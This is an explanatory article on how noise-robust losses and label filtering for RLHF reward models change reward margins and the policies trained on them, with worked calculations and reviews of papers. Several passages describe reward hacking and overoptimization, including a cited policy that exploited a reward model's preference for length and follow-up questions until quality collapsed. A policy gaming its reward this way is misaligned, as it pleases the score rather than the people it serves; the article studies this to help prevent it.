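# How noise-robust training of reward models affects the policies trained on them

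## From noisy comparisons to an optimized policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements that people make easily but struggle to write down as rules. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a single score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Some of the comparison labels are wrong, and many training methods now aim to reduce the damage these errors do to the reward model.

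Learned scores are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use a verifier, a program that checks the answer. For open-ended work, some use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that another language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats verifiers, rubrics and RLHF as three branches of the same practice. Developers still use reward models where nobody can write a checker. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks without a checkable answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar reward model for open-ended conversation, which the company calibrates on fresh human labels. Developers also use them for image generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image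 Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a reward model trained on about five million human votes, after its developers had removed careless voters. Verifiers may not be able to replace reward models on open-ended tasks. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), gains on these tasks required a reward model, while training against a verifier reached a plateau whatever the prompts.

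### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording that preference make up one comparison.

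To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule that connects the numbers to the labels. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 and the Zuma answer −0.5, the margin is 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people would choose Ramaphosa. A margin of 0 implies an even split, a margin of 1 implies 73%, and a margin of 5 implies more than 99%.

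Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a margin of 2 and a correct label, the loss is 0.13, and the comparison hardly changes the scores. If the person clicked the wrong button, the loss is 2.13, and the label pushes the margin in the wrong direction about seven times as strongly as the correct label would push it in the right one. The standard loss therefore gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the reward model has already learned, and many of those labels are wrong.

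Only the margins between scores matter, because adding ten points to every response leaves every probability unchanged. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) choose the zero point so that human-written demonstrations score 0 on average. The best size for a margin depends on how consistently people prefer one response to the other. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds. If every label for that kind of pair favours A, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so no finite margin minimizes it.

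Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a reward model implies and the frequencies with which people prefer each response. For example, a margin of 2 implies that people will choose the higher-scoring response in 88% of pairs. If they choose it in only 70% of the pairs with that margin, the reward model is overconfident, because 70% justifies a margin of about 0.85. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran this check at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They concluded that, with calibrated scores, a given gain in reward should translate into a predictable rate of human preference, as long as the scores stay in the range that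 the check covered. They also found that this relationship no longer held once training pushed scores much higher.

### From a score to a policy

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. For the question about South Africa, one might draw sixteen answers and show the user the top one. Bai and colleagues used this method to collect part of their data, most often with sixteen samples.

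Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that score better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Many recent projects, including Beam, use a related algorithm, GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others in its group.

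Left to itself, such training can carry the policy a long way from sensible text. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting policy. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, leaving out an optional term for ordinary text, the quantity to maximize is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

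where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and β the strength of the penalty. If the new policy gives a response ten times the probability that the old one gave it, the response pays a charge of 2.3β. A large enough margin outweighs the charge, so the scale of the scores decides how far the policy will go for a given β. The spread of the scores matters as well. Reward variance is how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a given policy is likely to produce; if all sixteen answers about South Africa score between 1.4 and 1.5, the variance is low and the scores hardly separate one answer from another.

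The reward model only approximates what people want. Researchers call its score the proxy reward, and they call the score treated as the truth in an experiment the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured both by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. The large model's score was the gold reward. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and their scores were the proxy rewards that the policy was trained to maximize. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is called overoptimization. The paper also fitted formulas that predict the gold reward from the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one.

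In reward hacking, the policy earns high proxy reward through responses that are not better. If a reward model learned from comparisons like the one about South Africa to score answers higher when they advise checking a recent source, a policy that added this advice to an answer about the boiling point of water would be hacking that reward. In a similar real case, Reflection AI had to penalize unnecessary follow-up questions and self-validation in Beam's answers. It also penalized length because the reward model scored longer responses higher. In the company's first training recipe, held-out quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model.

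### How many labels are wrong

The oldest evidence of noise in comparisons comes from asking two people to judge the same pair of responses. Bai and colleagues compared the judgments of Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers on about 320 examples, which they suspected were harder than average. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who had not passed a screening test. Their reward models predicted the training group's labels with 72.4% accuracy, about the same as the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other.

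Agreement of 72.6% is compatible with very different error rates, so the remaining 27.4% can't simply be read as error. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong 16% of the time. Two labellers will then agree on about 73% of pairs. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two labellers will again agree on about 73% of pairs. Agreement between single judgements can't distinguish these two cases, though a reward model should treat them differently.

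Newer estimates use software instead of second opinions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. The paper also presents a method that leaves suspect examples out of training.

| Dataset | Estimated noise rate | Examples checked | Who labelled them |
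|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | about 118,000 | People and a language model |
| HelpSteer | 3.6% | about 28,000 | People |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | about 98,000 | A language model |
| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | about 322,000 | People |
| SHP | 47.8% | about 355,000 | People |

The estimates vary widely, and the highest is hard to take literally. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were reversed at random, they would be little better than coin tosses. The figure is probably so high partly because Pan and colleagues work with single responses, each labelled good or bad, rather than with comparisons. A good response can still lose to a better one, just as a poor one can win against something worse. If "bad" means only "lost its comparison", a classifier that judges each response alone will disagree with many labels that correctly record the original choice. The low estimates can also miss errors, because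 the classifier agrees with labels that are wrong in a predictable way and doesn't flag them. UltraFeedback's language-model annotator could therefore make consistent errors in more than the estimated 6% of labels.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cross-checked whole comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowd workers' choices. The study trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their margins for each pair, where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The average was negative on about 25% of pairs, so the models together scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label. For one prompt, about how to study efficiently for a test, the average margin was −5.86. At the other extreme, a refusal to give out a singer's home address outscored a response that supplied one by 9.16.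 The margin was 0.0027 for a request for help with a running routine, where both responses only asked what the user had in mind.

Neither label would be a mistake for the last of these pairs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label held-out pairs, and its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. So the pairs with the lowest margins seem to be mostly mislabeled, with a broad band of near-ties above them. This is good evidence of error but not proof, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases that people lack. The 25% is better read as a rough estimate of the share of suspect labels than as the dataset's true noise rate.

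### Three things called noise

Strictly speaking, a comparison is noisy if its label contradicts the preference it is meant to record, and the noise rate is the share of such comparisons in the data. In practice, people use "label noise" to mean at least three different things.

A random flip is a label reversed for reasons unrelated to the responses, as when an inattentive worker clicks at random. Random flips weaken the recorded preference. If 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels get reversed, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting margin shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, though A still ranks higher. In practice, people make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs, so Pan and colleagues let the error rate vary from example to example.

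Split opinion can produce the same labels as random error. If 70% of people prefer A, about three in ten labels in a representative sample will favour B. Those labels are wrong as a record of the majority view but right as a record of how people divide, and a reward model can learn from them that the margin between A and B should be about 0.85 rather than 8.5. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model always marked its higher-scoring response as preferred, so a near-tie received the same label as a large difference in score. The labels contained no errors, but they were miscalibrated because they dropped the gold model's confidence. Gao and colleagues had to rescale the proxy scores afterwards, using labels that kept the probabilities.

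Systematic bias is an error that many labellers share. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Language models used as judges have other biases, such as favouring long answers that are factually wrong. Collecting more labels from the same source does not average out these errors. A calibration check against the same labellers does not reveal the errors either, because a reward model that reproduces the bias will predict the labellers' choices well.

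### Two expectations about cleaner reward models

Developers have two main ways to limit the damage from wrong labels. They can replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a robust loss, which is designed to reduce the effect of those labels, or they can filter out comparisons they judge to be mislabelled or reverse their labels. With either method, they hope to get a reward model closer to what people prefer. The central question is whether a policy optimized against such a model hacks its reward less, or whether the cleaning produces overconfident rewards that are easier to exploit.

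Pan and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on noisy labels memorizes errors, policy optimization amplifies them, and the policy ends up exploiting the reward model's blind spots. On this optimistic view, removing the errors should leave the policy less to exploit.

The opposite expectation comes from near-ties, where people disagree about which response is better. If a method treats every minority vote as a mistake, it removes the evidence of that disagreement, and the reward model learns a larger margin between the responses than people's preferences justify. An optimizer that responds to the size of the reward will then optimize the policy for that exaggerated difference. Reflection AI had a similar problem, though noise cleaning did not cause it. When the company used raw preference scores as the reward, the scores saturated during training and gave near-maximal reward for marginal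 or nonexistent differences in quality.

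## What robust losses do to reward margins

A robust loss keeps every comparison and changes how strongly each label moves the scores. Depending on the loss, the margins can be smaller than people's preferences justify, about right, or unlimited.

One pair of responses is enough to show this. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, so the true preference probability p is 0.9 and the matching margin is log 9, or 2.20. Random errors then reverse a quarter of the labels, which makes the flip rate e equal to 0.25. The share of recorded comparisons that A wins is

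q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e = 0.70

Many of the losses below come from work on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between two scores. A loss written for DPO therefore also works for a reward model if an ordinary reward margin replaces that difference.

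### The plain loss

Write m for the margin and L(m) for −log σ(m), the Bradley-Terry loss on one comparison. With many labels for the same pair, the average loss is

q L(m) + (1 − q) L(−m)

The slope of the loss is σ(m) − q, which is zero when σ(m) = 0.70, at a margin of 0.85. If everyone preferred A, A would win 75% of the recorded comparisons and the margin would be log 3, or 1.10. So a reward model that fits the noisy frequencies perfectly is underconfident and gives no pair a margin above 1.10, however clear the choice.

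Real datasets rarely have many labels per pair. When a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, no finite margin minimizes the plain loss. A reward model with enough capacity and enough passes over the data can fit each label separately, and its margins then grow without limit in favor of the response labeled better, even when the label is wrong. The plain loss can leave margins too small or far too large on the same data, depending on how much the model averages over similar pairs and how much it memorizes.

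Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied training that stops long before memorization, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They assume that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example cluster around two directions. If the clusters are well separated and the sample is large, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero even at flip rates approaching one half. If the clusters are poorly separated, the same result takes far more data. The guarantee covers only the sign of the margin, so a model that gave our pair a margin of 0.01 would satisfy it.

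### Why flipped labels no longer fit one score

Under the Bradley-Terry model, margins add up. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats a third response C by 2.20, then A beats C by 4.39, and 98.8% of people should prefer A to C. After the flips, A wins 70% of comparisons with B, B wins 70% with C, and A wins 74.4% with C. Those shares imply margins of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07. But the first two add up to 1.69, not 1.07, so no set of scores can reproduce all three. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, minimizing the plain loss gives margins of 0.65, 0.65 and 1.30.

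The order survives in this case, but it can change in others. Suppose we add a response D that beats C by 5, which makes D the best of the four, and that people compared D only with C and never compared A with C directly. The plain loss then puts A 1.69 above C, through their comparisons with B, and puts D only 1.08 above C. It wrongly ranks A above D, even with unlimited labels and purely random flips. This happens because the flips compress large margins more than small ones, so the two moderate margins between A and C add up to more than the single large margin between D and C.

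### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this distortion of the log-odds and compare two ways of using a known flip rate. Label smoothing, the older one, treats each label as right with probability 1 − e:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m)

Smoothing dilutes labels that the flips have already diluted, so it doesn't correct for the noise. A's effective share falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the margin that minimizes the loss falls to 0.41. Even a unanimous preference gets a margin of only 0.51. Smoothing helps when the model memorizes individual labels. The smoothed loss for a single label is lowest at σ(m) = 0.75, so the margin stops growing at 1.10. Wang and colleagues used the same loss to train reward models.

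Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

robust loss = [ (1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.25 this is 1.5 L(m) − 0.5 L(−m). Suppose the correct label favours A. The recorded label favours A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, so the average loss is

0.75 [1.5 L(m) − 0.5 L(−m)] + 0.25 [1.5 L(−m) − 0.5 L(m)] = L(m)

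The effects of the flipped labels cancel, so the loss is the same as it would be with clean labels. With enough labels, the best margin for our pair is therefore 2.20, and the chain from A to C no longer distorts anything.

The cancellation works only when right and wrong labels are averaged together. On a single comparison, L(m) shrinks to zero as the margin grows, while L(−m) grows roughly in proportion to the margin, so the robust loss approaches −0.5m. It is about −5 at a margin of 10 and −50 at a margin of 100. Because the loss has no lower bound, a memorizing model can always reduce it by moving the scores further apart, and at large margins each additional unit still lowers it by about 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that the parameters and the score differences stay within fixed limits.

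In the paper's analysis, robust DPO trained on labels with flip rate e also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as plain DPO needs with clean labels. That is four times as many at e = 0.25 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. The noise in the loss also grows with the margin, and the paper's variance formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 times the margin at e = 0.25.

A bigger practical problem is that somebody has to choose e. If the developer assumes a rate e′, the robust loss treats the true preference probability as

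(q − e′) / (1 − 2e′)

For our pair, e′ = 0.1 gives a margin of 1.10, e′ = 0.2 gives 1.61, and the correct 0.25 gives 2.20. At e′ = 0.30, an overestimate of just five percentage points, the formula gives a probability of 1 and the margin becomes infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still presents robust DPO as the treatment for noisy labels, suggests rates between 0.05 and 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned the rate on held-out data and found that 0.1 worked best on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

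The loss also can't distinguish error from split opinion. If 70% of people prefer A and every label is correct, setting e to 0.25 produces a margin of 2.20 instead of 0.85.

### Putting the flips inside the likelihood

Another option is to let the model predict the recorded label, flips included:

loss = −log[ (1 − e) σ(m) + e σ(−m) ]

The bracket is the probability that a noisy labeller marks A as better. It fits the data best when it equals 0.70, which requires σ(m) = 0.9 and again gives a margin of 2.20. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at the right margin, although its average differs from the clean loss. Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside because of this bias. If the developer sets e too high, the best margin can become unlimited, as with robust DPO. This happens for our pair at e = 0.30.

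The two losses behave very differently on a single label. The loss that models flips inside the likelihood can't fall below −log 0.75, or about 0.29, and it flattens as it approaches that floor. Memorization still enlarges margins, but the gradient soon becomes small. The loss is also flat where the scores strongly contradict the label.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a recent version of this idea that also estimates how reliable each annotator is. It alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability w that each label is correct, given the current scores and the annotator's estimated reliability. The second trains on the label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. At a margin of −4 and a reliability of 0.75, w is about 0.05.

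Right after the method computes w, the disputed label still pulls training towards the recorded preference, but only weakly. The net pull is w − σ(m), or 0.034 here, and it stays positive as long as the annotator's reliability is above one half. Cao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they say that, for a noisy label, the second term flips the direction of training towards the true preference. They prove that the method recovers the annotators' true reliability if the model is already perfectly calibrated. Added to four DPO-style algorithms, the method generally raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by up to 7.0 percentage points.

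### A correction for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do without a common flip rate. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own correction term δ and minimizes

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

over the scores and the corrections together. A large δ can explain why a label contradicts the scores, and λ sets the price of that explanation. For a given margin, the best correction is

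δ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0 )

With λ = 0.25, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is 1.10. A label with a margin above 1.10 in its favour gets no correction, so its loss is unchanged. A label with a margin of −4 gets a correction of 5.10, which brings the sum of margin and correction to 1.10, where the slope of the loss has magnitude λ. So no label's gradient with respect to a score can exceed λ in magnitude.

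With many labels per pair, our 25% flips and λ = 0.25, the cap makes margins too large for near-ties and too small for clear choices. A pair on which people split 51 to 49 gets a margin of 1.13 when the true margin is 0.04, and a 99/1 pair gets 2.37 when the true margin is 4.60. The 90/10 pair gets 2.12, close to the true 2.20, but this is largely luck, since λ = 0.1 would give 3.11.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the true reward when errors are sparse. The error bound includes the fraction of labels that are corrupted, so it shrinks to zero only if that fraction does as the dataset grows, which excludes a constant flip rate of 25%. The theorem also sets the penalty at a value equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, where every correction is zero and the method reduces to the plain loss, so the evidence for the correction term comes from the experiments.

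### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same constant K for every margin. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = σ(−m), is an example, with K = 1. If a fraction e of the labels flip at random, the average loss becomes

(1 − 2e) × (average loss on clean labels) + eK

At e = 0.25, the expected loss on noisy labels is half the clean loss plus 0.25. So the same reward model minimizes both losses, and finding it doesn't require knowing e.

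Training a reward model with a symmetric loss makes the size of its margins a less reliable measure of how strongly people agree. For our pair, the average sigmoid loss is 0.7 − 0.4σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. The same is true of any pair with a majority on one side, so the loss pushes the margin towards infinity whether people split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The push on the 99/1 pair is 49 times as strong at any given margin, so that pair will have the larger margin whenever training stops. The ramp loss, which is piecewise linear, goes flat at a margin of 1, so it stops pushing both pairs at the same margin. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that symmetric losses preserve the order of responses without recovering exact reward values. In *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning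 on Diverse Tasks*, Byun and Perrault (2025) put a symmetric loss into the PPO update instead, which leaves the reward model's margins unchanged.

### How hard one label pulls

The table below shows how strongly a single comparison pushes the margin towards its recorded label, measured as the negative slope of the loss. At a margin of −4, the scores strongly contradict the label, and at a margin of 4, they already agree with it. Losses that need a flip rate use e = 0.25, and R³M uses λ = 0.25.

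| Loss | Best margin for the 90/10 pair | Pull at −4 | Pull at 0 | Pull at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Label smoothing | 0.41 | 0.732 | 0.250 | −0.232 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | 1.482 | 1.000 | 0.518 |
| Flips inside the likelihood | 2.20 | 0.034 | 0.250 | 0.012 |
| R³M | 2.12 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| Sigmoid | unlimited | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

Robust DPO has the strongest pull in every column. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its pull always exceeds that of the plain loss by e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.5 here, and that the pull of smoothing is always lower than that of the plain loss by e. They accept that robust DPO moves more aggressively in the wrong direction on a flipped label, and rely on the correct labels to outweigh this. The last column matters more for overconfidence, because on a label that the scores already fit with a margin of 4, robust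 DPO pulls about 29 times as hard as the plain loss, while smoothing reduces the margin.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) examines how the influence of a flipped label changes as the scores contradict it more strongly. For plain, smoothed and robust DPO, the influence levels off above zero, and it is largest for robust DPO. The proposed alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the pull by a power of σ(m), so the influence shrinks to zero. The paper says that no existing method has this property, but its theorem covers only five losses. It does not cover the sigmoid loss or the loss with flips inside the likelihood, and the pull of a disputed label vanishes under both.

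Vanishing influence slows correction when the scores are wrong and the label is right. Suppose a reward model starts with a margin of −4 on our pair. The average pull back towards A is 0.68 with the plain loss but only 0.02 with the loss that includes label flips in the likelihood, so the model will take far longer to correct its mistake with the second loss.

These calculations all assume that labels are flipped at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead flipped labels based on response length, creating a bias towards shorter responses. Under this noise, Dr. DPO, another noise-robust loss, ranked held-out pairs less accurately than plain DPO once the flip rate reached 20%.

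### Is the right ranking enough?

If a symmetric loss gets the ranking right and the margins wrong, does the policy suffer? Nishimori and colleagues prove that it at least improves. They call a reward rank-preserving if, for every pair of responses, the one with the higher true reward also gets the higher score. Their theorem concerns the policy that maximizes the score minus the KL penalty described earlier. This policy has a known form:

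π(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If r is rank-preserving, the average true reward under π is higher than under the starting policy π₀.

A short proof uses the ratio W = π(y)/π₀(y), which measures how much the new policy favours each response. W averages 1 under π₀. The gain in average true reward R is therefore

E[RW] − E[R] E[W]

with all averages taken under π₀, and this is the covariance of R and W. A rank-preserving score makes W higher whenever R is higher, so the covariance is positive.

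The theorem does not determine how large the gain is. Suppose the starting policy chooses A and B equally often, the true margin is 2.20, and β = 1. For a reward margin m, the optimized policy then chooses A with probability σ(m). A margin of 0.41, from smoothing, raises the average true reward by 0.22. A margin of 0.85, from the plain loss, raises it by 0.44, the correct margin by 0.88, and an unlimited margin by 1.10. All four rewards satisfy the theorem, but so does one with a margin of 0.001, which barely changes the policy or its average true reward.

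The unlimited margin gives the best result in this example because the ranking contains no mistakes, which is a very demanding assumption. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response and a mediocre one 49.5% of the time each and a terrible one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 2.2, 0 and −5. The average true reward is 1.04. A reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the terrible response an 8. At β = 1, the optimized policy produces the terrible response 86% of the time, and the average true reward drops to −4.0. If all the scores were divided by ten, the ranking would be just as wrong, but optimization would raise the average slightly, to 1.10. The harm from a ranking error therefore depends on the size of the margins, which the theorem doesn't specify.

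Real reward models don't rank responses perfectly. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, an error rate that does not depend on the responses, and some chance of every possible pair of responses appearing in the training data. A preference dataset covers only a tiny part of what a language model can write. Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to one-sided noise by observing that swapping the two responses reverses the label. This handles labellers who favour whichever response comes first, but not the paper's own example of a labeller who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality, because those errors depend on the content. The paper lists noise that varies from pair to pair as future work.

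### What symmetric losses did in experiments

Nishimori and colleagues first trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit has the higher true reward. With 30% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss ranked 80.9% of test pairs correctly and the plain loss 66.2%. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss ranked 91.2% correctly and the plain loss 89.8%. So even on this simple task without added noise, the sigmoid loss misranked about one pair in eleven, which violates the theorem's main premise. The researchers also clipped the scores to between −20 and 20, which kept the margins from growing without limit.

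The language-model experiments used the DPO form of each loss. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the model's answers was more helpful than a reference answer. The table gives the win rates with no added label flips and with 30% of labels flipped. ROPO here is a mixture of the plain and sigmoid losses.

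| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 30% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.6 | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.0 | 60.4 | 56.6 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 82.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |

Flipping labels hurt the sigmoid loss least. On UltraFeedback, its score fell by half a point, while plain DPO's fell by 3.3. But the sigmoid loss was already three points ahead before any labels were flipped, so either the original labels are quite noisy or the loss helps for some other reason. Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO, even though it was given the exact flip rate. This comparison is uncertain because the paper's appendix prints the robust loss with the sign of its second term reversed, which turns it into label smoothing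 multiplied by a constant. If the code has the same error, the experiment didn't test robust DPO. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "Robust" from the title and claims "competitive or higher performance" in high-noise settings.

None of these runs trained a separate language reward model and then optimized a policy against it, the setting where unlimited margins could do the most harm.

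### Robust reward models under PPO

Chowdhury and colleagues did run that test for robust DPO. The task was to continue film reviews so that they were positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, then ran PPO on GPT-2 Large for one pass over the prompts. The average true reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. Under DPO, label smoothing lowered the reward instead, to 0.83 after 1,000 steps compared with 0.88 for the plain loss.

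The robust loss succeeded here, but the conditions suited it. It used the true flip rate. The reward model trained on 16,000 comparisons, or 1.6 passes over the data, which left little time to memorize labels and inflate margins. Chowdhury and colleagues had also removed every pair whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less, and before the flips, the labels always favored the better review. With no near-ties or split opinion in the data, overconfident margins were unlikely to do damage.

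Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M with PPO on three simulated robots, measuring the return as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. When labels were noisiest on the closest pairs, R³M usually did better than the plain loss. At the middle noise setting, it raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 for the Ant robot and from 0.41 to 0.65 for Hopper. In a harsher test, they reversed the labels of the quarter of pairs with the largest true differences. R³M still did better, but its returns were only 0.16 to 0.26, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for the plain loss. R³M limits the influence of surprising labels, so it can't help much when those labels include most of the informative ones.

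Bukharin and colleagues took these figures from the policy with the highest true return in each run. They also collected new comparisons from the current policy throughout training, so the reward model kept receiving labels on the policy's latest behaviour. Both choices make reward hacking harder to see. In the language experiments, they used R³M only in its DPO form. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, it raised Llama-2 7B's win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarization. They did not flip any labels in these runs, and R³M gave a non-zero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summarization ones.

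## What filtering and relabelling do to margins and policies

Filtering and relabelling involve checking each label separately, whereas a robust loss applies the same formula to every comparison. The reward model can then be trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so any change in the margins comes from the change in the data.

### Small-loss selection

Most filters exploit the order in which neural networks learn. Early in training, networks pick up easy patterns that many examples share, and they memorize the exceptions later. A wrong label tends to contradict the shared patterns, so its loss stays high for a while. *Co-teaching* (2018), a paper on training classifiers with very noisy labels, used this to pick out the labels that are probably correct. Applied to a reward model, small-loss selection works like this:

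1. Take a batch of, say, 64 comparisons and compute the margin that the current reward model gives each one in favour of its recorded label.
2. Turn each margin into a Bradley-Terry loss and sort the batch by loss.
3. Keep a fixed share with the lowest losses, for example 51 of the 64, and set the other 13 aside.
4. Update the reward model on the 51 and move on to the next batch.

A low loss means a large margin, so this routine keeps the comparisons where the reward model already agrees most with the label. It also sets aside 13 comparisons from every batch of 64, even if all the labels are correct.

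An untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, so *Co-teaching* starts by training on whole batches and gradually keeps a smaller share of each. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) found it more stable to train each network normally until convergence and only then start filtering. Waiting that long is risky for a reward model, because once it has memorized a wrong label, that example has a low loss and the filter keeps it.

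### What happens to a contested pair

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 70 choose A. The plain loss is lowest at a margin of log(70/30), or 0.85, where each vote for A has a loss of 0.36 and each vote for B has a loss of 1.20. A filter that drops the 20 labels with the highest loss therefore drops only votes for B.

| Treatment | Votes for A | Votes for B | Best margin | Implied share preferring A |
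|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Drop 20 | 70 | 10 | 1.95 | 87.5% |
| Reverse 20 | 90 | 10 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Drop 30 | 70 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |
| Reverse 30 | 100 | 0 | unlimited | 100% |

If 30 people really prefer B, every treatment makes the reward model overconfident in A. Once all 30 votes are gone, nothing in the data limits the margin.

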